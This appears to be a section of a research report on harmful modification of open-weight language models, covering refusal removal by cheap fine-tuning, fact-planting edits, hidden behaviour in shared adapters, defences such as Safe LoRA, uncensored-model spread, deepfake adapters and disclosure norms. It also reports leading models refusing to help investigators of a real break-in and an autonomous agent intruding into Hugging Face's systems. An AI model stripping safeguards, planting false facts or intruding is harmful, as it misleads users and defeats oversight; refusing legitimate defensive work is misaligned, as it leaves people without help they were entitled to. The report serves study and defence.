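Filtering training data seems to do little for simple dispositions such as refusing harmful requests or avoiding abusive language. When other groups filtered toxic and harmful text out of the training data, their models sometimes became easier to manipulate with prompts. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from one of these groups and found that the filtered versions were not consistently more resistant to fine-tuning than the unfiltered ones.

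O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove precise scientific knowledge because such knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas a disposition such as complying with requests doesn't depend on any particular document. A model may even need examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. If the researchers are right, filtering can limit a model's capability but not its willingness to comply.

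Casper and colleagues report that Wallace and colleagues tried a form of filtering for OpenAI's gpt-oss and found it ineffective, which casts doubt on how well filtering works in practice. The result is important because gpt-oss is far more capable than the models in *Deep Ignorance*, whose training O'Brien and colleagues deliberately stopped at a modest level.

Casper and colleagues think that the result may depend on details of the filtering. Removing a whole scientific field seems to work better than removing a narrow topic. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how much computation they used to filter it. Larger models may also need more thorough filtering, or may work out missing facts from the remaining text. OpenAI's worst-case biology tests also gave the model a web browser, and filtering does not protect against information a model can look up.

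We can't tell which explanation is right without more detail about OpenAI's filter. *Deep Ignorance* is good evidence that filtering can keep a small model ignorant of a subject through a fairly long attack, but it doesn't settle whether the same would hold for a leading model.

### Defences for a provider that runs the fine-tuning

A provider that fine-tunes models for customers can inspect the data and restrict the training. It can also correct the adapter before anyone uses it. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, took the last approach. They subtracted the weights of a developer's base model from those of its chat model, layer by layer. The difference, V, records what instruction and safety training changed. Safe LoRA projects a customer's update ΔW onto the directions in V:

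projected update = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ ΔW

It then compares the projected update with the original. If the two point in similar directions, it keeps the original. Otherwise, it uses the projected version.

Suppose V contains only the direction (1, 1) and the threshold is 0.35, which Hsu and colleagues used in one experiment. An update of (3, 1) projects to (2, 2). The cosine of the angle between them is 0.89, so Safe LoRA would keep the original update. An update of (1, −0.8) projects to (0.1, 0.1), with a cosine of 0.11, so Safe LoRA would replace it with the projection, removing nearly all of the change. In practice, Hsu and colleagues mostly used a faster approximation of the formula.

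Hsu and colleagues got their most dramatic result when they trained Llama 2-Chat 7B only on harmful examples. This raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 3.0% to 95.8%, and Safe LoRA brought it back to 3.0%. But this was an easy test, because the update contained nothing worth keeping and Safe LoRA could replace it in every layer. In a harder test, they mixed harmful examples into 1,000 dialogue summaries. Safe LoRA cut the share of harmful requests answered from 45.5% to 8.8%, while the summary quality score fell only from 50.7% to 49.8%.

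Safe LoRA also worked when the damage was accidental. After training on harmless general instructions, the model answered 86.7% of harmful requests, and Safe LoRA reduced this to 6.7%. The first figure probably overstates the danger, since Hsu and colleagues counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as answering the request. When GPT-4 rated the model's responses for harmfulness from 1 to 5, the average was 2.25 before Safe LoRA was applied and 1.09 after.

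Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, restricted the training itself. Their method, GuardSpace, runs harmful prompts through the model and records the vectors that enter each layer. It uses these to split each weight matrix into a part that matters for refusing, which it freezes, and a part that doesn't, from which it builds the starting adapter. It also places a projection matrix P in front of the adapter, so the layer's output for an input x is:

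(W′ + BAP)x

One defence adds a projection to the LoRA adapter that removes the input directions harmful prompts use. For such a prompt, the adapter adds almost nothing to the output of the frozen weights, so the model should refuse as before. AlphaEdit, a model-editing method, protects old facts in much the same way.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B on school maths problems. With GuardSpace, 3.6% of answers were harmful and accuracy on the maths problems was 28.0%, compared with 14.4% and 26.0% with the best previous method. But Liu and colleagues' objection to AlphaEdit, that real inputs leave few directions completely unused, probably applies here too. The projection can also protect only against prompts that resemble those used to build it.

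Another possible defense is to freeze the layers that seem to control refusal and let customers train the rest. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested this on six models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Freezing helped on some models when only a few harmful examples had slipped into the data by accident. With a hundred harmful examples, refusals almost disappeared on all six, because training did its damage in the unfrozen layers. Hase and colleagues' result on locating facts is consistent with this.

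Freezing looked somewhat more effective when measured by a safety classifier, which rated fewer answers as unsafe from the frozen models than from the unfrozen ones. Some answers without an explicit refusal still warned about the law or ethics and gave no harmful help. Lee and colleagues also tested a repair that removes the strongest parts of a harmful update. It restored refusals on four models after a short attack, but failed on one of them against an attacker who knew about the repair. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might adapt to Safe LoRA in the same way.

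None of these methods can stop someone who has downloaded the weights, because that person can run ordinary fine-tuning without them. A provider can project every update or freeze certain layers because it runs the training on its own machines. The methods still help honest developers. The clinic in the earlier example could apply Safe LoRA to its adapter to reduce the risk of accidentally weakening refusals, without collecting more data.

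### Finding an edit

An investigator who subtracts the original weights from the edited ones can see that something changed and, if the edit was made with ROME, find a clue to its subject. The ROME update contains the row (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where k* is the subject's key, so multiplying that row by C recovers the direction of k*.

In the earlier two-number example, ROME added the row (0.2, 0.8) to the matrix, and C had the diagonal entries 4 and 1. Multiplying this row by C gives (0.8, 0.8), which points the same way as the edited key, (1, 1). An investigator could calculate the keys for a list of likely targets, such as drugs or election candidates, and look for a match. This gets harder after a large batch of edits, which mixes many keys, or after further fine-tuning, which adds its own changes.

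An investigator who doesn't have the original model for comparison has to look for signs of editing in how the modified model processes a fact. One approach is to train a classifier to distinguish edited facts from learned ones. Its developer would edit many facts into a model, record the internal vectors and answer probabilities for edited and untouched facts, and train the classifier on those records.

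Such a classifier needs a very low error rate to be useful against a single planted fact. If an investigator checks 10,000 facts and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones, it will raise about 100 false alarms and at most one correct alarm. The planted fact also has to be among the 10,000 checked. A classifier is therefore more practical for someone with a short list of sensitive subjects, such as a hospital checking a model's answers about the drugs the hospital prescribes.

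Work by Cheng and colleagues suggests that a general scan of a model's activity would miss most edits. They compared internal vectors in original, edited and fine-tuned versions of three models, using prompts about edited facts and unrelated tasks. The edited models' vectors largely overlapped with those of the originals, while the fine-tuned models' vectors were clearly separate. The comparison was visual and based on 80 prompts, so it doesn't rule out that a more sensitive detector could find the edits.

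### Reversing and eroding edits

Anyone with the original weights can easily reverse an edit by restoring the old matrix. Someone who lacks them but knows which fact is false can make a second edit with the right answer, though the model may still give the false answer when the question is reworded.

Further fine-tuning might remove an edit even if nobody knows it is there. Cheng and colleagues tested this in 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data had nothing to do with the edited facts. The table shows the percentage of edits that worked before and after fine-tuning, for 1,000 edits from the zsRE dataset:

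| Model and editing method | Before (%) | After LoRA (%) | After full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 99.0 |

Full fine-tuning removed most of the edits from Llama 2 and almost none from GPT-J. The individual figures should be read with some caution because the paper swaps the LoRA and DoRA results between two of its tables and prints one row of results under two different datasets. It also calls the drop from 93% to 50% the largest, although its results include bigger ones. But the broad finding that edits often weaken and often survive fine-tuning appears across the models and methods.

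Cheng and colleagues attribute the losses to the size of the changes. Fine-tuning altered the internal vectors much more than editing did, in a direction almost unrelated to the edit, so it could overwrite an edit without being aimed at it. Edits tended to last when the new answer was a common word, such as "English" or "piano", and were more likely to disappear when it was rarer.

Fine-tuning can remove an edit without restoring the correct answer. In one example, an edit changed an artist's place of work from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered "London". Fine-tuning can also activate an edit that had previously failed. Cheng and colleagues think this happens when fine-tuning removes an edit that was blocking another from the same batch.

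Fine-tuning only some of the layers removed more edits than fine-tuning all of them. Cheng and colleagues made 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2 and measured how often the model preferred the planted answer to the original one. It did so in 100% of cases after editing and 90.6% after they fine-tuned every layer, but in 57.8% when they fine-tuned only the edited layers and 60.3% when they fine-tuned only the others. An unedited model preferred the planted answer in about 20% of cases, so many edits remained even after they fine-tuned only the edited layers. Doing so also lowered the score on the fine-tuning task from 81.0% to 65.4%.

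A company that fine-tunes a doctored model therefore can't rely on that training to remove the harmful edits. These experiments also used at least 100 edits at a time, whereas an attacker may make just one. On some models, edits made in smaller batches survived LoRA better, which suggests that a single edit could be fairly durable, but the study did not test that case.

### Tracing where a model came from

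Provenance methods help establish which base model a variant came from and what has happened to it since. Casper and colleagues describe three kinds: watermarks, heritage inference and proof of training.

A watermark is a mark added to a model to identify it. Some watermarks slightly change how software picks each word of an answer, but a user who runs the model can switch that software off. More durable ones are part of the weights. The developer may train the model to behave distinctively in certain situations, or add a faint pattern of noise across the weights that a test can later detect. A stronger mark is harder to remove but easier to notice, and researchers still struggle with this trade-off, according to surveys of these methods.

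Heritage inference doesn't require an embedded mark, because fine-tuned models usually remain very similar to the model they came from. Researchers have reconstructed family trees of models from the weights alone and developed statistical tests for whether two models were trained independently. Someone who suspects a particular base model can also check for LoRA by subtracting one of the base model's weight matrices from the variant's. If the suspicion is right and LoRA was used, the difference will have the adapter's low rank, apart from small rounding errors. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank-16 adapter, 16 directions would account for almost all of the difference, whereas with the wrong base model it would normally be spread over thousands.

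These tests can help a developer enforce a licence, or help a hosting site group related models when it moderates uploads. But they identify a model's ancestor without showing whether the changes were harmful. They would trace both a medical adapter and one that removes refusals to the same base model.

Proof of training addresses the model's history more directly. A developer creates a cryptographic record that lets others verify that a model went through a particular training process, without revealing the private details. This could give the hospital that downloads a fine-tuned model some assurance that nobody edited it along the way. However, it works only if each developer in the chain chooses to produce such a record, and someone who has planted a false fact has an incentive not to.

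## What happens to modified models once they are shared?

Once someone shares a modified model, other people compress it, copy it to more accounts and sites, and build applications on it. Researchers can count the copies but know much less about the harm those copies cause. The clearest evidence of harm comes from image generators, where people use small adapters to make sexual images of others without their consent. Hosting rules, licences and EU law apply to shared models, but none reliably reaches a person who removes a model's safeguards.

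### From one upload to several copies

The most recent large count is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (September 2026). The company searched Hugging Face for models that appeared between January 2024 and early March 2026, and used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results. It found 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. Most of these copies were quantised, which makes a model small enough to run on a home computer.

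The originals have an average of 2.4 compressed copies each, but the copies are spread unevenly. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies from one producer's 192 originals.

The people who remove safeguards from models are mostly different from those who make compressed copies of them. 10a Labs identified at least 1,055 producers of models without safeguards, 61% of whom had published a single model. Copying is far more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the compressed copies. One of the three takes public requests. Another has converted more than 26,000 models of every kind, and those without safeguards make up only 6% of its output. A model without safeguards can therefore spread through accounts that have no particular interest in such models.

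Production sped up in November 2025, when a free tool automated the removal step. Releases of originals rose from about 89 a month to an average of about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. The tool doesn't seem to explain the whole increase. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026, which leaves roughly 155 a month from other sources, well above the old average. However, 21% of all originals had no indication of how they were made, so the tool's share may be higher.

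### Why deleting an upload doesn't delete the model

When Hugging Face deletes a model's page, copies in other accounts stay up. If it deleted all 3,471 originals, the 8,164 compressed copies would remain. These make up 70% of the files and are the versions ordinary users can most easily run. One of the three big copying accounts has since disappeared from the site, along with its 936 models. 10a Labs says further copies of those models persist elsewhere but gives no count.

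Other sites also mirror models hosted on Hugging Face. In an earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) searched five other platforms for 11,598 of these models and found 3,826 (33%) on at least one. Most were on OpenCSG and ModelScope. Even if every host cooperated, someone could cheaply strip the safeguards from the developer's original release again.

Deleting models can still reduce their use. A few accounts do most of the copying, so 10a Labs argues that acting against them would cut supply more than acting against producers. Others could replace them, since compression software is free, but would need time to build the same automated systems. Convenience also seems to affect how many people use these models. New applications built on them rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. The rise began before the automated removal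 tool existed and coincided with the growth of a service that makes compressed models easy to install.

### Why the counts differ

The two studies' headline figures, 3,471 and 11,598, look far apart. Most of the gap disappears once both include compressed copies and merged models (blends of two or more models):

| | 10a Labs | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | January 2024 to March 2026 | March 2022 to July 2025 |
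| Compressed copies | 8,164 | 8,647 |
| All other models | 4,018 | 2,951 |
| Total models | 12,182 | 11,598 |
| GitHub applications found | 1,643 | 229 |
| Applications classed as malicious | 411 (25%) | 14 (6%) |

The similar totals are partly a coincidence, because the studies cover different periods and use different definitions. 10a Labs counted models whose makers had removed safeguards, while Lin and colleagues counted any model that lacked proper safeguards, including some that never had them. Their list includes GPT-J, the 2021 model on which Meng and colleagues tested their editing methods.

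That choice has a large effect on the download figures. The models in the cybercrime study averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. About 73 million of those were downloads of seven ordinary releases from Mistral and EleutherAI, none of which is a stripped copy of another model. Download counts are also a poor measure of use. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that automated software keeps downloading old models that nobody is really using.

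Both studies relied on software to classify models. Lin and colleagues trained a neural network on the links between models and their training data, then tested 84 of the models it identified. These complied with 69% of harmful requests, compared with 23% for 22 models with safeguards. 10a Labs used GPT-5 and had no person check its classifications, so the error rate is unknown. Its report also cites a third study, by Sokhansanj, which counted 8,608 models and found that they complied with 74% of unsafe requests, so "uncensored" models still refuse fairly often.

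Of the 562 fine-tuned models in the cybercrime study whose makers described their method, 492 used LoRA or QLoRA and only 39 had every weight trained. Another 548 models came from a technique that changes the weights without any training.

### What people build with them

Model counts measure availability rather than use. Applications on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, are slightly closer to actual use, but the studies disagree about them. 10a Labs classed 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that depends on missing safeguards. It classed the other 75% as ambiguous, but it had no harmless category, so even a tool that summarises documents counts as ambiguous.

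Lin and colleagues had two security professionals read the code and descriptions of 229 applications over seven days. The reviewers judged that most were benign and that 14 (6%) were malicious, all for erotic role-play or storytelling. The difference between 6% and 25% probably reflects different definitions and search methods as much as any change over time.

The cybercrime study traced 52 commercial websites to models without safeguards, and 43 of them offered what it calls malicious services. But 37 of the 52 offered erotic role-play, which is legal between adults and chatbots in many countries, although some of the material involved child abuse themes. Ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. The study also found 32 listings on three underground forums that mentioned these models. Some advertised services, and others explained how to set one up.

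These counts are good evidence that models without safeguards are easy to get, but only weak evidence of how much crime those models cause. Neither study counted fraud losses, infected computers or attacks, or tested whether criminals did better with these models than without them. Most of the GitHub projects also seem to be small. The 1,643 that 10a Labs found had about 11,600 stars (user bookmarks) in total, an average of seven each.

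### Sexual images made without consent

LoRA works on image generators as well as language models. Artists use adapters to reproduce a style, and other people use them to depict a particular person. Harm from images is more direct than harm from text. A sexual image of a real person can hurt them as soon as it circulates, whereas a fraudulent email hurts nobody until someone sends it and someone else believes it.

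Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, searched Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image models, for variants made to depict identifiable people. They found nearly 35,000, mostly on Civitai, which users had downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Many were LoRA adapters. About 96% of the variants targeted women, and the people depicted ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. The study counted models and downloads, not the images made with them. Not every depiction is sexual, but many of the models showed signs of being intended for sexual images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have also become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse material.

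Civitai changed its rules in May 2025 and deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported in July that more than 5,000 of them had reappeared on Hugging Face. So about one in ten came back within weeks on one other site, and the rest became at least somewhat harder to find.

People don't need to download a model to use it, because Hugging Face lets them run models in a web browser through pages called Spaces. The European nonprofit AI Forensics tested nine of the most popular image-editing Spaces, and seven undressed a woman in a photograph on request, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) also monitored requests to such tools and found that 73% were sexual. Of those, 83% sought to undress or sexualise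 a person, which is about 61% of all requests. Of the people targeted, 95% were women, and 6.7% of the requests targeted a minor. Only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of moderation.

These figures cover all image editors, not only those that use adapters. They still matter for adapters, because a host that barely moderates tools running on its own machines is unlikely to inspect small files that people download. The EU was close to banning "nudify" apps in July 2026, but Stan notes that the same tools don't have to be apps. In the US, the Joint Economic Committee (2026) raised concerns with Hugging Face about its efforts to protect women and children.

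### Hidden behaviour in shared files

A shared adapter can also carry hidden behaviour, and Casper and colleagues warn that anyone in the long chain of people who modify an open model could introduce it. Nobody knows how common this is, but ordinary malware is easier to count. In November 2026 a researcher scanned all 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face and found five that contained a program giving an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that users had downloaded them 2,428 times before the site disabled them, and that one copy was still available elsewhere. A scanner can recognise a program hidden in a file, but a behaviour learned in training is harder to detect because it is stored in weights like any others.

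### What the hosts forbid

Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual content made without consent, content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", and content meant to generate malicious code. The company can delete uploads and close accounts. ConductAtlas' archived record, *Hugging Face Content Policy*, dates the rules to April 2025 and shows no change by October 2026. One clause, apparently aimed at users in Australia, requires uploaders to reduce the risk that others will use their models to make child abuse or pro-terror material.

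Hugging Face's policy doesn't clearly forbid removing a model's safeguards. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, reports that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having no safeguards. According to the article, in early October Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model, that the uploader had advertised for offensive cyber operations. It left up the same uploader's other models with safeguards removed, as well as models that other accounts advertised for attacks. Hugging Face did not explain why it treated them differently.

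A rule about what a model is "designed" for is hard to apply to a file of weights. If two uploads contained the same weights, but one was described as a hacking tool and the other as an unrestricted assistant, only the first would clearly break the rule. An uploader could comply by changing only the description.

Enforcement of the clearer rule on sexual images has also been patchy. In July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models explicitly named as tools for making pornographic images of female celebrities.

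One problem is that moderation depends on complaints. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page, reporting a model opens a public discussion. A person depicted in a sexual model would therefore have to find it and then draw attention to it.

Of the 11,598 models in Lin and colleagues' study, 16.5% carried Hugging Face's "not for all audiences" label. Lin and colleagues report these as the only models flagged for breaking the site's rules, but the label is a content warning. According to Hugging Face, it exists to spare people violent and sexual content they didn't ask for, and ConductAtlas notes that uploaders can add it themselves. The true rate of enforcement is unknown, partly because models that the site had already deleted wouldn't appear in the study.

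GitHub's rules are more explicit. It allows "dual-use content" for security research, including malware and exploits, because it thinks publication benefits defenders overall. It forbids projects designed to make sexual images of people without their consent, and judges each project in context, including how its makers configure and market it. 10a Labs classed hundreds of applications as malicious, which suggests that GitHub's rules are also hard to enforce at scale.

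### Licences

A licence can forbid harmful uses, and Hugging Face encourages developers to choose licences that do. But a licence is an agreement between the developer and the user, so to enforce it the developer has to discover the breach, identify the user and go to court, possibly in another country. Methods for tracing a variant to its base model help only with discovering the breach. Some licences don't restrict harmful uses. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone modify the model for any purpose.

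Even simple commercial terms often go unenforced. In the cybercrime study, 25 of the 98 open models behind the 52 websites had licences that restricted commercial use, and 25 of the websites were breaking such terms. If developers don't stop a business that openly charges for their model, they will have more trouble stopping an anonymous user who pays nothing.

### When a modifier becomes a provider under EU law

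The EU's AI Act gives the provider of a general-purpose model duties such as documenting the model, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. Guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025 explain when these duties apply to someone who modifies another company's model. As a rule of thumb, the modifier becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original, and the duties then cover only the modification.

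A low-rank update could reach that threshold in principle, because the computation depends mainly on how much text passes through the model, not on how many weights change. By Thinking Machines Lab's calculation, full training costs about three units of computation per weight for each token, and LoRA about two. If the developer trained on D tokens, the original cost is 3D per weight, and a third of that is D. A LoRA run on d tokens costs 2d, so it crosses the threshold when:

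2d > D, or d > D/2

The modifier would have to train on half as much text as the original developer. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so the LoRA run would need about 7.5 trillion. If the clinic trains its adapter on 300 notes of 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times, it trains on 900,000 tokens, about one eight-millionth of what it would need.

If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computation was used to train the original model, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations for most models. LoRA training of an 8-billion-weight model would reach this threshold after about one trillion tokens. The largest LoRA runs in Biderman and colleagues' comparison used 20 billion tokens on a slightly smaller model, which took less than 2% of the threshold computation.

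A rich attacker could cross the one-third threshold. OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours. A third of that is 700,000 hours, which would cost about $2 million at Runpod's price, within the seven-figure budget that Wallace and colleagues imagined for their worst-case attacker.

The rule makes sense for deciding who has in effect built a new model, and it spares the clinic a lot of paperwork. But it depends on how much computation a change takes rather than how dangerous the change is, so someone can remove a model's refusals or plant a false fact in it without becoming a provider. Other laws may still apply to what the person does with the model.

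### The case for unrestricted models

Security professionals have a good reason to want models that don't refuse. They test a company's defences by attacking its systems with permission, and their requests to a model can look exactly like a criminal's, so a model that refuses criminals will often refuse them too. Researchers also need modified models to study how safeguards fail, as OpenAI, FAR.AI and others have done.

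Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that these models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities, according to a Taiwanese summary of the Transformer article (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). Woodward also told Stokel-Walker that criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the finished models to everyone is a different matter. The developer of one tool for removing safeguards says most of the demand comes from legitimate research.

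The models' labels don't support that last claim very well. In the cybercrime study, 413 of the 11,598 models were advertised for offensive security, 3,446 for erotic role-play and 5,056 for general unrestricted content. A researcher could use a general model, so the labels aren't conclusive, but much of the demand seems to come from people who aren't trying to defend or attack networks.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the company's systems in July, and how staff detected and analysed the attack largely with AI of their own. The incident shows that defenders benefit from capable models, but not that they need models without any refusals. Some open models, such as GLM-5.2, comply with offensive hacking tasks as released, so defenders would gain little from versions with the refusals removed.

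Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks, partly because nobody can control a model after its release. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how models refuse, is more torn. 何 reports that Arditi wants researchers to look for ways to customise models without removing every safeguard. One example would be an adapter that relaxed refusals only for security work. It would be hard to make because, as Lermen and colleagues found, a model trained to comply with some requests tends to comply with others too.

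## What do researchers publish, and what do they hold back?

Researchers who study harmful modification usually publish their findings but withhold any model they trained to be harmful. Those who develop ordinary editing and fine-tuning methods tend to publish their code as well. A company that releases an open-weight model faces the same decision on a larger scale, because other people will modify whatever it publishes. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.AI held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks for security reasons, which gives some evidence of what a delay can achieve.

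### What a study can release

Researchers who study model modification can release at least six things separately: the idea, the exact procedure, the code, the training data, the test questions and the modified weights. The idea is the finding that something works, for example that an adapter that takes little compute to train can remove refusals. Publishing it warns developers, but also lets attackers know that the effort will succeed. The procedure and the code save time for anyone repeating the work, whatever their reasons. The modified weights take the least skill to use, because the recipient only has to run them.

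Test questions can be used as training material, even though they look like the safest item to publish. In OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues trained the model partly on public sets of biology questions that other researchers had written to measure models. There is therefore some reason to share a test only on request, even if its questions contain no dangerous answers.

### What researchers decided

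Lermen and colleagues, who removed the refusals from Llama 2-Chat 70B, withheld the modified model's weights and protected them against theft to prevent direct misuse. They also withheld the training data and their exact methods to make the work harder to repeat and the result harder to misuse. They offered their test questions on request. They published the general technique, the cost and, under a content warning, a selection of the model's harmful answers.

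Wallace and colleagues also withheld their maliciously fine-tuned models. They accepted that describing the process might help attackers, but judged that the benefits of openness outweighed the help their high-level details would give. They describe the type of training and the broad kinds of data they used, so a skilled reader learns more from their paper than from the one by Lermen and colleagues.

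O'Brien and colleagues released the models and code from *Deep Ignorance*. They had less reason to hold back, because the filtered models contained less knowledge of dangerous biology than ordinary ones. Hu and colleagues, who invented LoRA, published their software along with trained adapters for several models.

The table compares these decisions with those in two editing papers from late 2026. Fu and colleagues' DynEdit inserts long passages, and Chen and colleagues reduced the overlap between edits.

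| Work | What the researchers changed | Procedure and code | Resulting models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues | Removed refusals | General technique only | Withheld |
| Wallace and colleagues | Removed refusals, trained for dangerous skills | High-level description | Withheld |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Filtered the training data | Code released | Released |
| Hu and colleagues | Adapted models to ordinary tasks | Code released | Adapters released |
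| Fu and colleagues | Edited long passages | Code in the paper's supplement | None released |
| Chen and colleagues | Edited thousands of facts | Public code, settings and instructions | None released |

The two groups that withheld their procedures had set out to make a model harmful. The editing researchers treated their code as ordinary software, although the same kind of code can plant a false medical claim. Decisions about what to withhold therefore seem to depend more on the purpose of the research than on what the software can do.

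### Impact statements and the NeurIPS checklist

Researchers often write a short statement about how others might misuse their work. Meng and colleagues warned in the ROME paper that direct editing could add misinformation or bias to a model, and advised against relying on language models for facts in critical settings. They gave a similar warning with MEMIT and released the code for both methods.

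NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, asks researchers to complete a 16-question checklist, answering each question with yes, no or not applicable and a short justification. Researchers must give others some reasonable way to check their results. The conference encourages them to release code but doesn't require it. Someone who proposes a new algorithm should make clear how to reproduce it, so a researcher who withholds a procedure for safety reasons has to find another way to meet the reproducibility requirement.

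The question on broader impacts asks whether the paper discusses the work's possible good and bad effects on society. Under the guidelines, researchers should point out any direct path to harm. For example, a better image generator needs a warning about deepfakes, but a generic algorithm for training neural networks doesn't need one merely because someone could use it to train a deepfake model faster. By that test, LoRA probably needs no warning, but an editing method probably does. The guidelines also suggest ways to reduce harm, such as restricting access to a model or publishing defences along with attacks.

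Under a separate question, researchers describe what safeguards they put in place before releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. The guidelines mention usage rules, access restrictions and safety filters. According to the guidelines, effective safeguards are hard to provide, and researchers need only make a good-faith effort. The question covers data and models but not methods or code, so researchers who release only editing software can fairly answer "not applicable", even if the software makes misuse easier.

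The two editing papers gave opposite answers to these last two questions:

| Question | Fu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Does the paper discuss good and bad impacts? | Yes | Not applicable |
| Does it describe safeguards for risky data or models? | Not applicable | Yes |

Fu and colleagues wrote that malicious users could insert misleading information or bypass safety constraints, and that their method could lower the cost of doing so. They answered a question about safeguards with "the paper poses no such risks". The two answers can be consistent because the researchers released no models, but someone who read only the second would be misled.

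Chen and colleagues said they had identified no direct impact on society beyond that of model editing research in general, because they had studied a method, tested it offline and released no deployed system or edited model. As a safeguard, they released only code, settings and instructions, which they said reduced the risk of someone deploying an altered model.

Holding back the edited models has a small benefit, because a copy of Qwen with 2,000 altered facts could cause trouble if someone mistook it for the original. But Chen and colleagues' public code matters more than the models. It lets anyone who downloads Qwen make such a copy, and someone planting a falsehood would want to choose the fact anyway.

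The methods in both papers have nearly the same potential for misuse, so the checklist answers seem to reflect how each group read the questions. A checklist can make researchers think about misuse, but their answers are a poor guide to a paper's risk. Neither group withheld its code because of its answers.

### Does withholding slow anyone down?

Withholding a procedure has little effect if others can work it out quickly. Lermen and colleagues cite two other groups that removed safety training in 2023. One used smaller models and a very small dataset, and the other used OpenAI's fine-tuning service. By 2025, Wallace and colleagues could cite many published techniques and many unrestricted models already online.

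A procedure also stays secret only if every group that discovers it withholds it. If five groups discover it independently and each has an 80% chance of withholding it, the chance that all five do so is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten groups, it is about 11%. A careful group may therefore only delay publication until a less careful one discovers the procedure.

A test by Anthropic gives a rough idea of how much more people spend when a procedure is kept secret. Its researchers removed the refusals from GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion weights. Vonk (2026), in the personal blog post *Open weights, no brakes*, reports that this took about 2,200 GPU-hours and cost roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need closer to 600 GPU-hours, or about $1,200. On these figures, a newcomer who doesn't know the procedure would spend about $3,200 more on computing and would also lose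 time to failed attempts. That might deter a hobbyist but not a criminal group.

Releasing a convenient tool seems to matter more than publishing an idea. Researchers had described cheap ways to remove refusals by 2023, but the number of new models without safeguards rose most sharply after someone automated the work in November 2025. Researchers may therefore delay misuse more by not building or publishing such a tool than by leaving a few settings out of a paper. Once a good tool is public, though, another group gains little by keeping its own version private.

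Software security has a partial answer to the same problem. A researcher who finds a flaw in a browser tells the maintainer first and publishes the details after a repair is available. Anthropic told the maintainers first when its tests of GLM-5.3 turned up unknown browser flaws. But when researchers discover a way to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, the developer can't repair the copies that people have already downloaded, so researchers who withhold the method for safety might have to do so until the model is obsolete. The developer can still use the finding when training the next model, which is a reason to tell developers privately even if nobody else is told.

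### What withholding costs

Secrecy makes results harder to check. Outsiders can't find out whether the answers from Lermen and colleagues' model would have been useful to anyone, because they have neither the model nor the exact procedure. They can run their own version of the experiment, but a different result might only reflect a difference in method.

OpenAI's test raises a larger problem, because its reassuring results helped the company decide to release gpt-oss. Outsiders cannot examine the trained models or tell whether a better procedure would have made them more dangerous, although SecureBio took part in some of the biology tests, which provides a partial check.

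Open release has helped research on defences. Many tamper-resistance methods looked strong until other researchers attacked them, and those attacks required access to the models or the code. UK AISI says that some safety research, including part of its own work on model transparency, needs access to weights.

Defenders outside research also benefit from permissive models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, to investigate the July break-in after the safeguards on leading US models prevented them from helping. This is better evidence for permissive models than the general claim that security professionals want them, because it describes a real incident in which other models refused to help.

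### Methods and modified models

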